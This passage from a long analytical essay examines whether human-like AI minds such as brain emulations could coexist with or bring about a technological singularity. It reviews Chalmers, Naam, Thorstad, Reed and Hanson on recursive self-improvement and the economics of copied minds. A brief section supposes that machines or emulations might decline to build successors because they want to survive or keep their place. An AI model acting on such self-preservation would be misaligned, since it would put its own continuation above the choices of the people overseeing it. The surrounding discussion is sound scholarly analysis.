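2. Can human-like minds exist in the same period as a singularity?
3. Can one history contain both, perhaps centuries apart?

A yes to any of these questions implies a yes to those after it. If one mind fits both descriptions, then both are met in the same period, and therefore in the same history. A no to one question does not imply a no to the next, because two different minds might each fit one of the descriptions even if no single mind could fit both.

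Each cell in the table below shows whether a single mind could, without contradiction, be human-like in the respect on the left and do what the sense of "singularity" at the top requires. A horizon requires minds smarter than ours, an intelligence explosion requires minds of superhuman quality by the end, and a speed explosion requires only faster minds. Accelerating change and a jump in growth require no particular kind of mind.

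| Human-like in | Accelerating change | Horizon | Intelligence explosion | Speed explosion | Jump in growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | No | Yes, unless it hides its abilities | Yes, unless it hides its abilities | Yes, unless it delays its replies | No |
| Inner workings | No | Depends on the level of detail | Depends on the level of detail | No | No |
| Abilities, with none beyond a person's | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
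| Motives | No | Only with the strong claim | No | No | No |

The clearest contradiction is in the row for abilities. If "human-like" means that none of a mind's abilities exceeds a person's, that mind cannot also be superhuman in quality. There is no contradiction if the term means only that the mind has a human-like range of abilities.

Whether a mind's inner workings count as human-like depends largely on how closely they have to match a brain's. A mind made of simulated human nerve cells, connected in a new and better way, would have human-like cells but not human-like wiring. Vinge's rewired dog would likewise have a dog's cells but not a dog's wiring. Human-like motives are the easiest to reconcile with a singularity, since a vastly cleverer mind could still want company or status as people do. Such motives would conflict only with the claim that the future is absolutely unpredictable,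 because we would know at least roughly what that mind wanted.

Despite these contradictions, human-like minds could exist in the same period as a singularity, since the superhuman minds could be different ones. The length of the takeoff (the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence) affects how long they would coexist. Chalmers's argument requires only that AI go from human level to smarter than any human within decades, and from there to superintelligence within further decades, though many people imagine the whole takeoff lasting weeks. Human-like digital minds could have long careers during a takeoff that still counts as a singularity in his sense.

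The two pictures conflict more if each also describes daily life. Digital minds cannot live and work among us in a society much like today's while human affairs change beyond recognition. If the definition of a singularity includes von Neumann's phrase, the two pictures can only describe successive periods of one history, with the familiar society coming first.

### Did 2025 or 2026 qualify?

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, claimed in *The Gentle Singularity* that a singularity had begun, writing that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that people hotly debated the claim on social media, and suggested that new research might support it.

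Altman writes of an event horizon, but his essay is full of forecasts. He expected systems that can reach new insights to arrive in 2026, and thought robots that can do physical tasks might arrive in 2027. He thought people in the 2030s would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Someone who can predict this much has not reached Vinge's opaque wall. Altman's summary, "it's one smooth curve", describes accelerating change.

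Altman wrote that people were using AI to do AI research faster, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he conceded that it was not the same as an AI rewriting its own code without help. He also described future robots that would build more robots and chip factories, extending this feedback loop to production. By his account, accelerating change had arrived but an intelligence explosion was only beginning. The blogger TheZvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected to the essay's reassuring tone and argued that by default things will not turn out fine. That objection does not affect the definition, since a singularity can be gentle or terrible.

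In a summer 2026 post on his blog, Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith looked for signs of the singularity in ordinary life. He argued that machines smarter than people were "certainly here", citing an AI model's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem open for 87 years. Yet people still commuted, sat at computers and collected their pay. By his account, AI had not significantly disrupted employment, productivity growth was decent but not amazing, and slightly more people worked in long-distance trucking than ten years earlier.

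If Smith is right, growth has not jumped in the way Hanson describes, and human affairs have continued much as before. His evidence also falls short of superintelligence as Chalmers defines it, which requires a gap in intelligence as large as the one between a person and a mouse. Smith thinks such a gap may never open. He discusses AI researcher François Chollet's suggestion that intelligence has an upper limit, so that improving it is like making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Smith's own example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who sounds superhuman when discussing mathematics but like a fairly smart ordinary man when discussing where to get lunch.

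In an earlier post, republished by Asia Times, Smith called existing AI superintelligent on other grounds. He said it combines roughly human-level reasoning with the speed and memory that computers already had. One of his examples, a system that connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated biology laboratory, tested 6,000 combinations in each round. One commentator estimated that a human researcher might test 20 or 30 in a good month. In Bostrom's terms, this advantage comes mainly from speed and numbers. If thought does have a ceiling near the human level, machines could far exceed us only in those two ways, and the contradiction between human abilities and superhuman quality would never arise in practice.

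Smith himself gives a reason to doubt that speed and memory are always separate from quality. He suspects that some natural and social phenomena follow regularities too diffuse for any person to grasp or explain, but not for a machine that can hold enormous amounts of data in memory at once. He calls these "cloud laws" and offers human language as an example, since language models use it fluently although linguists never reduced it to simple rules. A mind that understood many such laws would be superhuman in quality, even if it were no better than a thoughtful friend at choosing a restaurant, because it would have insights that no person could reach by thinking longer.

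An unchanged daily life is weaker evidence against a coming explosion than it may seem. Smith quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who blames governance and other frictions for AI's slow effect on the economy. Such frictions could hide rapid progress inside laboratories for some time. Even in the idealised speed explosion, three of the four years pass before the designers think more than four times as fast as people, so daily life might look much the same for most of that time.

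## Whether human-like minds would lead to superhuman ones

An ordinary-looking present leaves open whether human-level machines would eventually set off an explosion. In his 2010 paper, Chalmers argued that they would, from three premises:

1. Equivalence: there will be human-level AI before long.
2. Extension: if there is human-level AI, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
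3. Amplification: if there is AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, there will soon afterwards be superintelligence.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon afterwards" means within decades. Each premise also assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. Chalmers calls anything that would stop them a defeater. A nuclear war, an energy shortage or a decision not to continue would count, but a simple lack of ability would not. If it did, the argument would show only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

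Hanson thought even this conclusion too weak to matter, because human intelligence is growing anyway. Average IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, and culture develops too, so people might become superintelligent without any AI. Chalmers replied to his critics in 2012 that this would take far too long. At three points a decade, scores would rise by 90 points in 300 years. That might take people beyond the cleverest people today, but the gain would be much smaller than the gap between a mouse and a person.

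The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. For human-like AI, the difficulty is getting from the equivalence premise to the extension premise, because Chalmers supports the two with different kinds of machine. His main reason for expecting human-level AI is that people could copy a brain, but copying a brain is not an obvious way to surpass it.

### Copying a brain

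In his argument from emulation, Chalmers says that the brain is a machine, meaning that its parts interact according to laws, and that people will be able to emulate it before long. The emulation would behave roughly as the original does, so it would be human-level AI by his behavioural standard.

Some philosophers and scientists deny that a computer could match human intelligence. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose think human reasoning exceeds what any program can do, and Hubert Dreyfus argues that people don't think by applying rules to symbols. Chalmers replies that the AI need not be a conventional computer. If the brain relies on an unusual physical process, as Penrose believes, engineers could build a device that uses the same process. The objection would be more serious if something non-physical affected the brain's behaviour. Chalmers sees little evidence of that but doesn't consider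 the matter settled.

Other critics in the 2012 exchange thought the brain might be too complex to copy in time. Chalmers allowed until the end of this century to simulate cells and their changing connections, another century for any other structure that matters, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He admitted these were guesses. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, objected that designing something smarter than ourselves would require complete knowledge of our own psychology. Chalmers answered that a brute-force copy requires little theory, and that understanding could come later, through experiments on the copy. That is a good answer for human-level AI, but anyone who wants to improve the copy will probably need some of the understanding that wasn't needed to make it.

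Chalmers's second argument for human-level AI was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced it there. Our own existence is therefore weak evidence that the task is easy. The separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses is better evidence, because we would be here whether or not octopuses were intelligent. Chalmers accepted that these doubts were serious enough to make the emulation argument the main one.

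### A better copy is not a cleverer brain

Chalmers's argument for AI beyond human level relies on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making AI that people can easily improve to make more intelligent AI. He points out that sexual reproduction, the usual way to make a human-level intelligence, is not extendible, because getting better at it would not produce more intelligent children.

Brain emulation has the same problem. If a team emulated an accountant's brain and then improved the scan, the model of each cell and the simulated chemistry, the emulation would match the accountant more closely. Once it could do everything the accountant could, greater accuracy would not make it more intelligent. With machine learning, engineers can train a system for longer or improve the learning algorithm, and Chalmers expects that systems that reach human level this way will soon pass it. He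 expects the same of artificial evolution, in which programs vary and the best survive. But neither method guarantees a human-like mind.

Chalmers suggests several ways round the problem, each with its own assumption. The simplest is to use emulations as researchers and run them fast or in large numbers. Ten thousand emulated AI researchers at 1,000 times human speed would do ten million person-years of work in a calendar year. This would help if human minds can find an extendible method at all and the search consists mostly of thinking, but it would help much less if testing each idea took a three-month experiment.

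Engineers could also modify the emulations, such as by adding cells or changing how regions connect. They would need to know which changes make a brain more intelligent or find out by trial. Trials would be far easier than with a living patient, since engineers could alter and test a copy of the software and go back to the original if the change failed. Still, most changes to a working brain would presumably damage it, and Naam expects even unmodified early uploads to have faults. The more changes engineers made, the less the brain's inner workings would resemble a human's.

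A third possibility is that researchers would learn from emulations how thinking works and then use that knowledge to build a different kind of AI. This assumes that a working copy of a brain would make the brain much easier to understand, which is plausible but unproven. A neuroscientist could record every cell in an emulation at once but would still have to interpret the recordings.

Bostrom similarly suggests in *Superintelligence* that the first emulation might be very hard to produce, but that improvements might then come quickly as engineers simplified the model so that it ran faster, or emulated more people. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts that early improvements could be rapid but finds no reason to think they would continue as far as superintelligence. He notes that Bostrom concedes that returns might soon diminish. The improvements Bostrom describes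 would make emulations faster or more numerous, but would not make any single emulation cleverer.

People could also improve their own brains with drugs, genetic changes, surgery or implants. Chalmers thinks this could start an intelligence explosion but not take it very far, because biological cells are slow and the brain's design might also impose limits. Eventually people would have to replace the biological core or design something new.

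Chalmers concludes that emulation would have to be combined with some other method to produce greater-than-human AI. On his account, then, human-like minds would lead to superhuman ones mainly by doing the research needed to build them, as human scientists might. The first superhuman mind could be as different from an emulated engineer as a chess engine is from the people who programmed it.

Human-like minds may not be necessary for superhuman ones either. Chalmers notes that self-improvement could in principle start with a system that is less intelligent than people overall but good at designing better systems. In 2010 he thought it unclear whether any such system was possible, since people were the clearest example of something that could create intelligence greater than its own. Such a system is easier to imagine now that language models are strong at programming but weak at remembering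 what they learn.

### The proportionality thesis

Amplification depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true and people create a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can create one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. A hundredfold increase, which Chalmers uses as an example of what superintelligence might require, would take 49 generations. The thesis needs to hold only for that many generations, and only for one type of system.

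Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious threat to the thesis. If a gain of 10 per cent led to a gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the total gain would be only about 21 per cent. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected in 2012 that gains might shrink in this way, so that the series reached a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument is about generations that each improve by at least a fixed margin. This answers the logical objection, but nobody knows whether there would in fact be enough such generations.

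Chalmers's main evidence is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He thinks the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad finds two faults in this example. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it is little evidence about the fortieth generation of self-improving machines. Second, it equates intelligence with design ability, though some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Thorstad adds that it is not obvious that the computers Turing designed could design anything. Both criticisms seem right to the extent that one famous engineer's case can't establish a general law.

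A teacher in an audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, we train a superteacher who teaches better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would leave present education far behind. Nobody expects this. A teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't reliably produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and every pupil has a human brain with limited capacity. Chalmers notes that designing AI might differ from teaching in these respects. A designer can give a successor more memory or a new architecture, but a teacher has to work with the pupil's existing brain. A team that insisted on keeping its emulations faithful would be limited in the same way as the teacher.

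Other critics argued that intelligence might not be able to exceed the human level. Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist, argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine from a more powerful class in the theory of computation. Chalmers replied that it wouldn't have to, because if human brains belong to the ordinary class, so do mouse brains, and intelligence already varies vastly within that class. Even if evolution had brought us close to the maximum, he argued, machines could still surpass us by being faster and more numerous. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He wrote that such a being would exceed us at least as much as we exceed a dog, if not as much as we exceed a mouse.

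In 2012, Chalmers wrote that the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his work had focused on it.

### When each improvement is harder than the last

Naam argues that the thesis could fail because the difficulty of many problems grows faster than their size. In computational chemistry, he writes, exact calculations for more than a few electrons take so much computation that no one bothers with them, and even the fastest approximate methods take four times as much work when the problem doubles in size.

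Suppose that the difficulty of designing a mind likewise grows as the square of its intelligence, and that a human team with a combined intelligence of 1 builds a machine with an intelligence of 2. The machine is twice as capable as the team, so it can solve a design problem twice as difficult. Because of the square law, its successor is only √2 times as intelligent, a gain of 41 per cent. The successor is 1.41 times as capable as the machine that designed it, so the next gain is only 19 per cent, followed by 9 and 4 per cent. The machines have intelligences of 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and 3.83, approaching but never reaching 4, which is twice the intelligence of the first machine.

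Naam concludes that there will be no takeoff unless difficulty grows in proportion to intelligence, or very nearly so. If difficulty grew as intelligence to the power 1.5, his series would end after two doublings, but at the power 1.1 it would end after ten, with machines about a thousand times as intelligent as the first one. That might well count as an explosion, even though the growth stops.

His series also assumes that each machine makes one attempt with a fixed amount of work, and that this work is of no use to later machines. Real research accumulates. A simple model of accumulation uses two quantities: S, the total research done so far, and A, the ability of the AI that now does the research. Both equal 1 at the start. Ability depends on accumulated research, and research accumulates at a speed equal to ability:

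A = S<sup>r</sup> and dS/dt = A

The number r is how many times ability doubles each time total research doubles. If r is 1/2, then dS/dt = √S, which gives S = (1 + t/2)² and A = 1 + t/2, so ability grows linearly. If r is 1, ability grows exponentially. If r is 2, then S = 1/(1 − t) and A = 1/(1 − t)², so ability reaches infinity at t = 1. In general, ability grows at a percentage rate proportional to A<sup>1 − 1/r</sup>. This rate rises with ability if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

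To put dates on this, suppose that the first machine, at its starting pace, would take ten years to repeat all the research done before it. Its ability would then grow as follows:

| r | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.25 times | 1.45 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 1.65 times | 2.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 100 times | Infinite since year 10 |

When r is 1/2, doubling ability takes four times the total research, which is Naam's square law. But progress no longer stops after one doubling, because a machine that can't yet design a better successor can keep working until it can, and its successor inherits the results. Naam's conclusion that there would be no takeoff still holds, because ability grows steadily and never explodes. In both his series and this model, the outcome depends on whether the difficulty of further progress grows faster or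 more slowly than the ability to overcome it.

### What the history of technology suggests about r

Naam's real-world example is Intel. The company uses tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, which help design the next ones. This loop has contributed to Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the doublings have not come faster. The example is weak because Intel's chips help its engineers but don't replace them, so the number of engineers does not double whenever the number of transistors does.

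Thorstad makes a more general argument from history. He is willing to grant that AI will approach human intelligence, but he denies that it will then improve rapidly for long enough to exceed humans by orders of magnitude. He considers the second claim extraordinary and thinks it needs extraordinary evidence.

Thorstad criticizes, among other things, a calculation by Bostrom in which a constant human effort alone would double a machine's intelligence every 18 months. The machine then adds its own effort, which starts equal to the human effort and grows with its intelligence. As a result, its intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad points out that world population also seemed to follow such a curve for much of the twentieth century, and a famous model from 1960 predicted an infinite population by 2026.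 Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion.

He also collects evidence that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chip makers kept up with Moore's law only by putting in far more people and money. Bostrom's assumption that constant effort produces regular doublings is therefore wrong for chips. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same decline, because easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

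But the eighteenfold fall in productivity does not by itself rule out an explosion. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled a little over four times. Each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of transistors, or an r of roughly 5. If chips could do all the research, and twice as many transistors did twice as much of it, this record would imply explosive growth.

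Thorstad's better argument is that doubling the number of transistors does not double the amount of research a computer can do. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would believe. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. On the figures above, each doubling of transistors would have to raise research ability by about 15 per cent to sustain an explosion, and growth would slow if the gain were smaller.

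The survey's findings depend partly on its choice of scales. Ratings in chess and Go are logarithmic. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so when a rating grows linearly, the odds grow exponentially. Chalmers had warned that his own argument might succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of it, and the same caution applies to evidence against it.

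Thorstad challenged believers to name a plausible measure of performance that has been growing exponentially, and wrote that nobody had done so. One candidate now is the length of tasks that AI can reliably complete on its own, which has been doubling roughly every four months according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). But companies have also been spending much more on AI each year, so this trend doesn't show how much AI itself has contributed to the progress.

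Thorstad's remaining objections concern what cannot be sped up. If engineers could make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the whole process would be only ten times as fast. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms across. These are good reasons to expect any intelligence explosion to end, but weaker reasons to think that none could begin. He concedes that declining research productivity may not prevent "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Such a jump might reach greater-than-human AI even if it does not reach superintelligence.

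### Evidence from AI research itself

Since about 2025, researchers have tried to judge the strength of the feedback directly. AI already helps write programs and run experiments at the companies that develop it, so they have a real loop to study. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that having a loop does not determine how fast anything grows. Better AI might not help with whatever part of research is holding up progress, and more research might not lead to better AI.

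Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure each loop's strength as a product of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 per cent. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI that is 1 per cent better raises research output by 0.5 per cent, and that 1 per cent more research output makes AI 1.2 per cent better. The product is 0.6, so the improvements die out, as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, and an initial gain of 1 per cent grows to a total of 2.5 per cent. A self-sustaining acceleration would need a product above 1. In a rough calculation published in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues find that the loops are not yet strong enough for this but appear to be getting stronger.

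Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a later stage, when AI systems can handle the whole process of developing AI, from choosing questions to training the new model. It concludes from empirical evidence that the feedback could then overcome diminishing returns, which in the simple model means that r for AI software could be above 1. This doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because as long as people do most of the research, better AI raises the total only a little, and a high r is not enough to start a runaway. Forethought also concludes only that this could happen, and the conclusion depends on a degree of automation that does not yet exist.

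Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent is the share of research work that Claude leads, not a measure of speed. If that 26 per cent took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. Making research a hundred times as fast would require cutting 99 per cent of the time it takes. Automation could therefore rise steadily for years while speeding up research only modestly, then speed it up greatly as the last human tasks disappeared. If a few of those tasks proved impossible to automate, that large speedup would not happen.

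Neither the rapid progress of recent years nor the lack of a visible break settles whether AI improvement has become self-amplifying, so an outsider could easily misjudge it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model that compares the strength of feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. In this model, AI can improve quickly without any self-amplification because its developers are productive. It can also become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration, and rising difficulty can later end the self-amplification. If companies share improvements, the industry as a whole can be self-amplifying even when no single company is.

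### Practice takes time

A loop in AI research might also produce machines that are good at AI research and little else. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating narrow capabilities, such as doing well on tests of AI development, from broad ones that are useful throughout the economy. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) thinks the difference would be decisive. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

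Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research. But he argues that getting good at most things requires practice, and that practice requires real problems and a reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Programming is unusual because the text of a program is the work itself, and the internet is full of programs. For most other work, the internet contains descriptions and advice. Training an AI on these, he writes, is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He finds that Claude can write convincingly about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

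He considers three ways in which an isolated laboratory might do without the outside world:

- It might develop AI that learns from far fewer examples. Reed replies that this doesn't help when there are no relevant examples at all.
- It might simulate the missing experience. He doubts that automated researchers could tell a good simulation from a bad one. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used programming test. He also thinks some information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until people make their choices.
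- It might create an AI that learns as it goes and would quickly master anything after leaving the laboratory. Reed asks how researchers could choose the best method of learning without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

The last reply is the least convincing. Our ancestors never had to learn calculus or fly aircraft, but the capacity for learning they evolved was good enough for both. A laboratory might likewise develop a general learner on artificial problems. Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess, and his case is much stronger for running a company or winning an election than for fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without waiting for real-world results.

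If Reed is right, the ability to design AI could grow explosively while most other abilities grew slowly. Chalmers foresaw a version of this problem and suggested that a better designer might at least be better at creating systems with other abilities, even if it lacked them itself. Reed would answer that the designer couldn't tell which of its creations was better at governing a country until one of them had tried.

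Brain emulations would partly escape this difficulty. An emulated surgeon would start with all the practice of the original, so she could work at a human level from the first day. To become much better than any human surgeon, she would have to learn from new operations, and thinking faster would not make her patients heal faster. At 1,000 times human speed, she would wait about 115 subjective years to see a patient's condition at six weeks. She could study in the meantime or slow herself down, but neither would make the result come sooner. In skills that are learned from such slow results, a human-like mind might remain close to the human level for a long time.

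### Whether the minds would want successors

Even if the feedback were strong enough, someone would have to choose to continue. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacles to a singularity are a lack of motivation and deliberate efforts to prevent it. People might decide not to create greater-than-human AI, or governments might forbid it. Machines might decline to create their successors because their designers made them reluctant or because they realised better machines would not be in their interest.

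Emulations would probably inherit the basic values of the people they came from, including a desire to survive. Emulated engineers might therefore hesitate to design something that could replace them. But human engineers have the same desire, and many are trying to build such machines now. A believer in the singularity could add that a single machine with a strong wish to create better ones would be enough. Chalmers thinks this may be right if that machine is the first of its kind. If others already exist, they might be able to control it.

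Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy agreed, in a discussion with David Chalmers, that the US government would probably not try to prevent greater-than-human AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. Emulations with human motives could have the same reason to build it, even if none of them wanted to be surpassed.

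## An economy of copied human minds

Emulations could transform the world just by working, even if they never built anything smarter than themselves. In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson (2016) assumes that companies can copy human brains onto computers cheaply, perhaps within a century, and that other kinds of AI are still less than halfway to human ability by then. Using textbook economics, he concludes that the world economy might double every month instead of every 15 years, even though the emulations, which he calls "ems", would all have minds close to the human range.

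He makes two more simplifying assumptions. The first is that people can switch an em on or off, copy it, erase it and change its speed, but don't know how to edit it beyond a limited set of tweaks. The second is that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. In a talk about the book, Hanson said that things nobody likes can happen in such a world because nobody is in charge of it. He said he was describing that world, not recommending it.

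### Copies and wages

Suppose a good programmer earns 50 dollars an hour, and the computer needed to run an em at human speed costs one dollar an hour. A company that scans one good programmer can make a thousand copies of her and offer their work for 40 dollars an hour. A rival with its own scan can offer 30, and the price keeps falling until it barely covers the computer. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once ems of a thousand different people compete for jobs and engineers have found a thousand useful tweaks. Biological humans couldn't live on such wages, so they would all have to retire.

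The ems would be poor but comfortable, because a beautiful virtual house costs very little to simulate. They might work 12 hours of each day they experience, and many copies would exist for only a few hours. In his talk, Hanson describes an em plumber who remembers a life of leisure, with only two hours of work a day for twenty years. Each day a thousand copies of the plumber each do a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day, so the copies together spend over 99 per cent of their time at work.

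Employers would copy only the best workers. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred people who are about as exceptional as Nobel laureates and Olympic gold medallists. Ems would therefore be like humans, but very unusual ones.

Ems could run at many speeds, and Hanson thinks 1,000 times human speed would be typical. Over a wide range, the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, so one em at 1,000 times human speed costs about as much as a thousand copies at human speed and does about as many hours of thinking. High speed would suit managers because they could coordinate more tasks. But Hanson says speed in itself should not increase economic growth much.

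### Why growth would speed up

Growth would increase because factories could make workers. Factories can already make machines quickly, but extra machines are of limited use without people to work with them. In a textbook model in which machines contribute a third of output and labour two-thirds, doubling the machines alone raises output by only 26 per cent, while doubling both machines and workers doubles it. The population doesn't double every 15 years, so the economy has grown mainly through better machines. If factories could also make computers that do workers' jobs, the economy could double about as fast as factories can reproduce themselves and everything in them.

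Reviews by the economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib) and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016, *Book Review*) quote Hanson's estimates of how long machines take to reproduce themselves with present technology. One type of 3D printer can print about half of its own parts in three days. If making the other half took equally long, the printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in about five weeks. Machine shops and factories need one to three months to produce machines equal to the ones they contain.

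Hanson expects innovation to matter less to ems than to us, because more of their economy's growth would come from adding workers and machines. Thorstad's evidence that good ideas are getting harder to find is therefore a weaker objection to this scenario than to an intelligence explosion. Growth wouldn't make the typical em richer, because a doubling of the economy would mostly mean twice as many ems. When a reader of Caplan's review asked what all this output would be for, Hanson answered that ems would mostly produce what they need to exist, such as computers, energy and cooling.

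### Two jumps in history

Hanson also extrapolates from past economic growth. The economy of human foragers doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 1,000 years, and the industrial economy has doubled about every 15 years. Each change of pace took less time than one doubling at the earlier pace.

On these figures, growth became 250 times as fast with farming and 67 times as fast with industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between 22 and 82 days. The book gives a range of one week to one month and settles on one month, partly because of the estimates for factories. In a later restatement, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, Hanson says the economy may double "every few months or faster", which fits the rounded figures better.

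The three eras contain only two jumps in growth, one almost four times as large as the other, and neither is evidence that copied minds would cause a third. The older figures are also rough. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter notes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) that they come from population growth, since there are no economic records from the Stone Age. Hanson himself calls the extrapolation "only a weak clue". The two past jumps show that a large and fairly sudden jump is possible, but not whether there will be another, or whether the next doubling time would be a week, a month or a year.

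### The same year from outside and inside

For people living at ordinary speed, monthly doubling would make the economy 4,096 (2<sup>12</sup>) times larger in a year. Humans would start out owning all the capital. Someone with $10,000 in investments that kept pace with the economy would have about $41 million a year later. Someone who owned nothing but their ability to work would have no income, and Hanson warns that such people would starve unless they had insurance or a share in other people's wealth.

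An em at 1,000 times human speed would experience each of those months as about 83 years. The table shows how monthly doubling would seem to ems at several speeds.

| Speed compared with a human | Experienced time per doubling | Growth per experienced year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 4,096 times |
| 10 | 10 months | 2.3 times |
| 180 | 15 years | 4.7 per cent |
| 1,000 | 83 years | 0.8 per cent |
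| 10,000 | 833 years | 0.08 per cent |

An em running at 180 times human speed would see the economy grow at the rate we are used to, while one at 1,000 times would see much slower growth. A person who works for 45 years today sees the world economy grow eightfold, but a typical em with a career of a hundred experienced years would see it grow only 2.3-fold. Hanson thinks this is one reason for ems to run fast. In *Researcher Returns Diminish* he argues that they would run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling of the economy, so that what they learned at the start would still be useful at the end.

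Hutter distinguishes insiders, software minds taking part in a singularity, from outsiders, biological humans watching it. If extra computing power sped up an entire virtual world, both the minds and their surroundings, the insiders would notice only that the outside world had slowed down. If the extra power went into more minds instead of faster ones, no single mind would become more intelligent. Outsiders would see the insiders speed up until they became impossible to follow, and after that outsiders couldn't tell whether intelligence was still increasing. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has really happened if neither group experiences one.

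Hanson's ems would notice the speedup more than Hutter's insiders, because their factories would not speed up with them. To an em running at 1,000 times human speed, a machine that takes a month to build would seem to take most of a human lifetime, and a one-hour flight would seem to last 42 days. Ems at this speed could meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they were within about 15 kilometres of each other, a distance at which light's round trip would seem to them to take a tenth of a second. For this reason among others, Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few dense cities.

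Ems would experience a single calendar year as a thousand years of modest growth in a society of hard-working people, while people outside would see the most abrupt economic change on record. Growth can therefore be both gradual and explosive for the same minds, if "explosive" refers to growth measured by the calendar.

### Could an economy double every month?

Caplan calls monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He thinks hundreds of bottlenecks would slow growth, including zoning rules, natural resources and any essential task that ems do badly and humans must do at their usual pace. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate.

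Hanson replied that people could have made the same argument before farming or industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them, and a city or nation that removed its obstacles first might come to dominate the world. In a second post for Econlib, Caplan answered that monthly doubling requires overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, not just a few. If ems arrived, he would give monthly doubling at most a one-in-a-million chance, and he predicted that at least 95 per cent of empirical growth economists would agree with him. According to Hanson's summary in *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan seems to accept that standard models predict much faster growth when factories can make substitutes for workers. Caplan objects that Hanson applies those models to a situation they were never designed for.

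The economist Dietrich Vollrath, quoted in *On Not Feeling the AGI*, gives a more precise version of the bottleneck argument. He points out that people treat many goods as complements, which means they want some of each. Someone who can buy shoes for almost nothing doesn't give up live concerts for more shoes. When machines can make some goods quickly, those goods become cheap, people spend more of their income on goods that are still slow to make, and growth in the whole economy falls towards the pace of the slow goods. This objection is strong if the customers are biological humans who want human performers, but weaker for an economy of ems, whose musicians would also be ems.

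Ems would still need metal, land and power. Sunlight reaches the Earth at roughly 9,000 times the rate at which humanity now uses energy. If energy use doubled every month along with the economy, ems would need all of that sunlight after about 13 months. More efficient computers could delay this, but each doubling of efficiency would add only a month.

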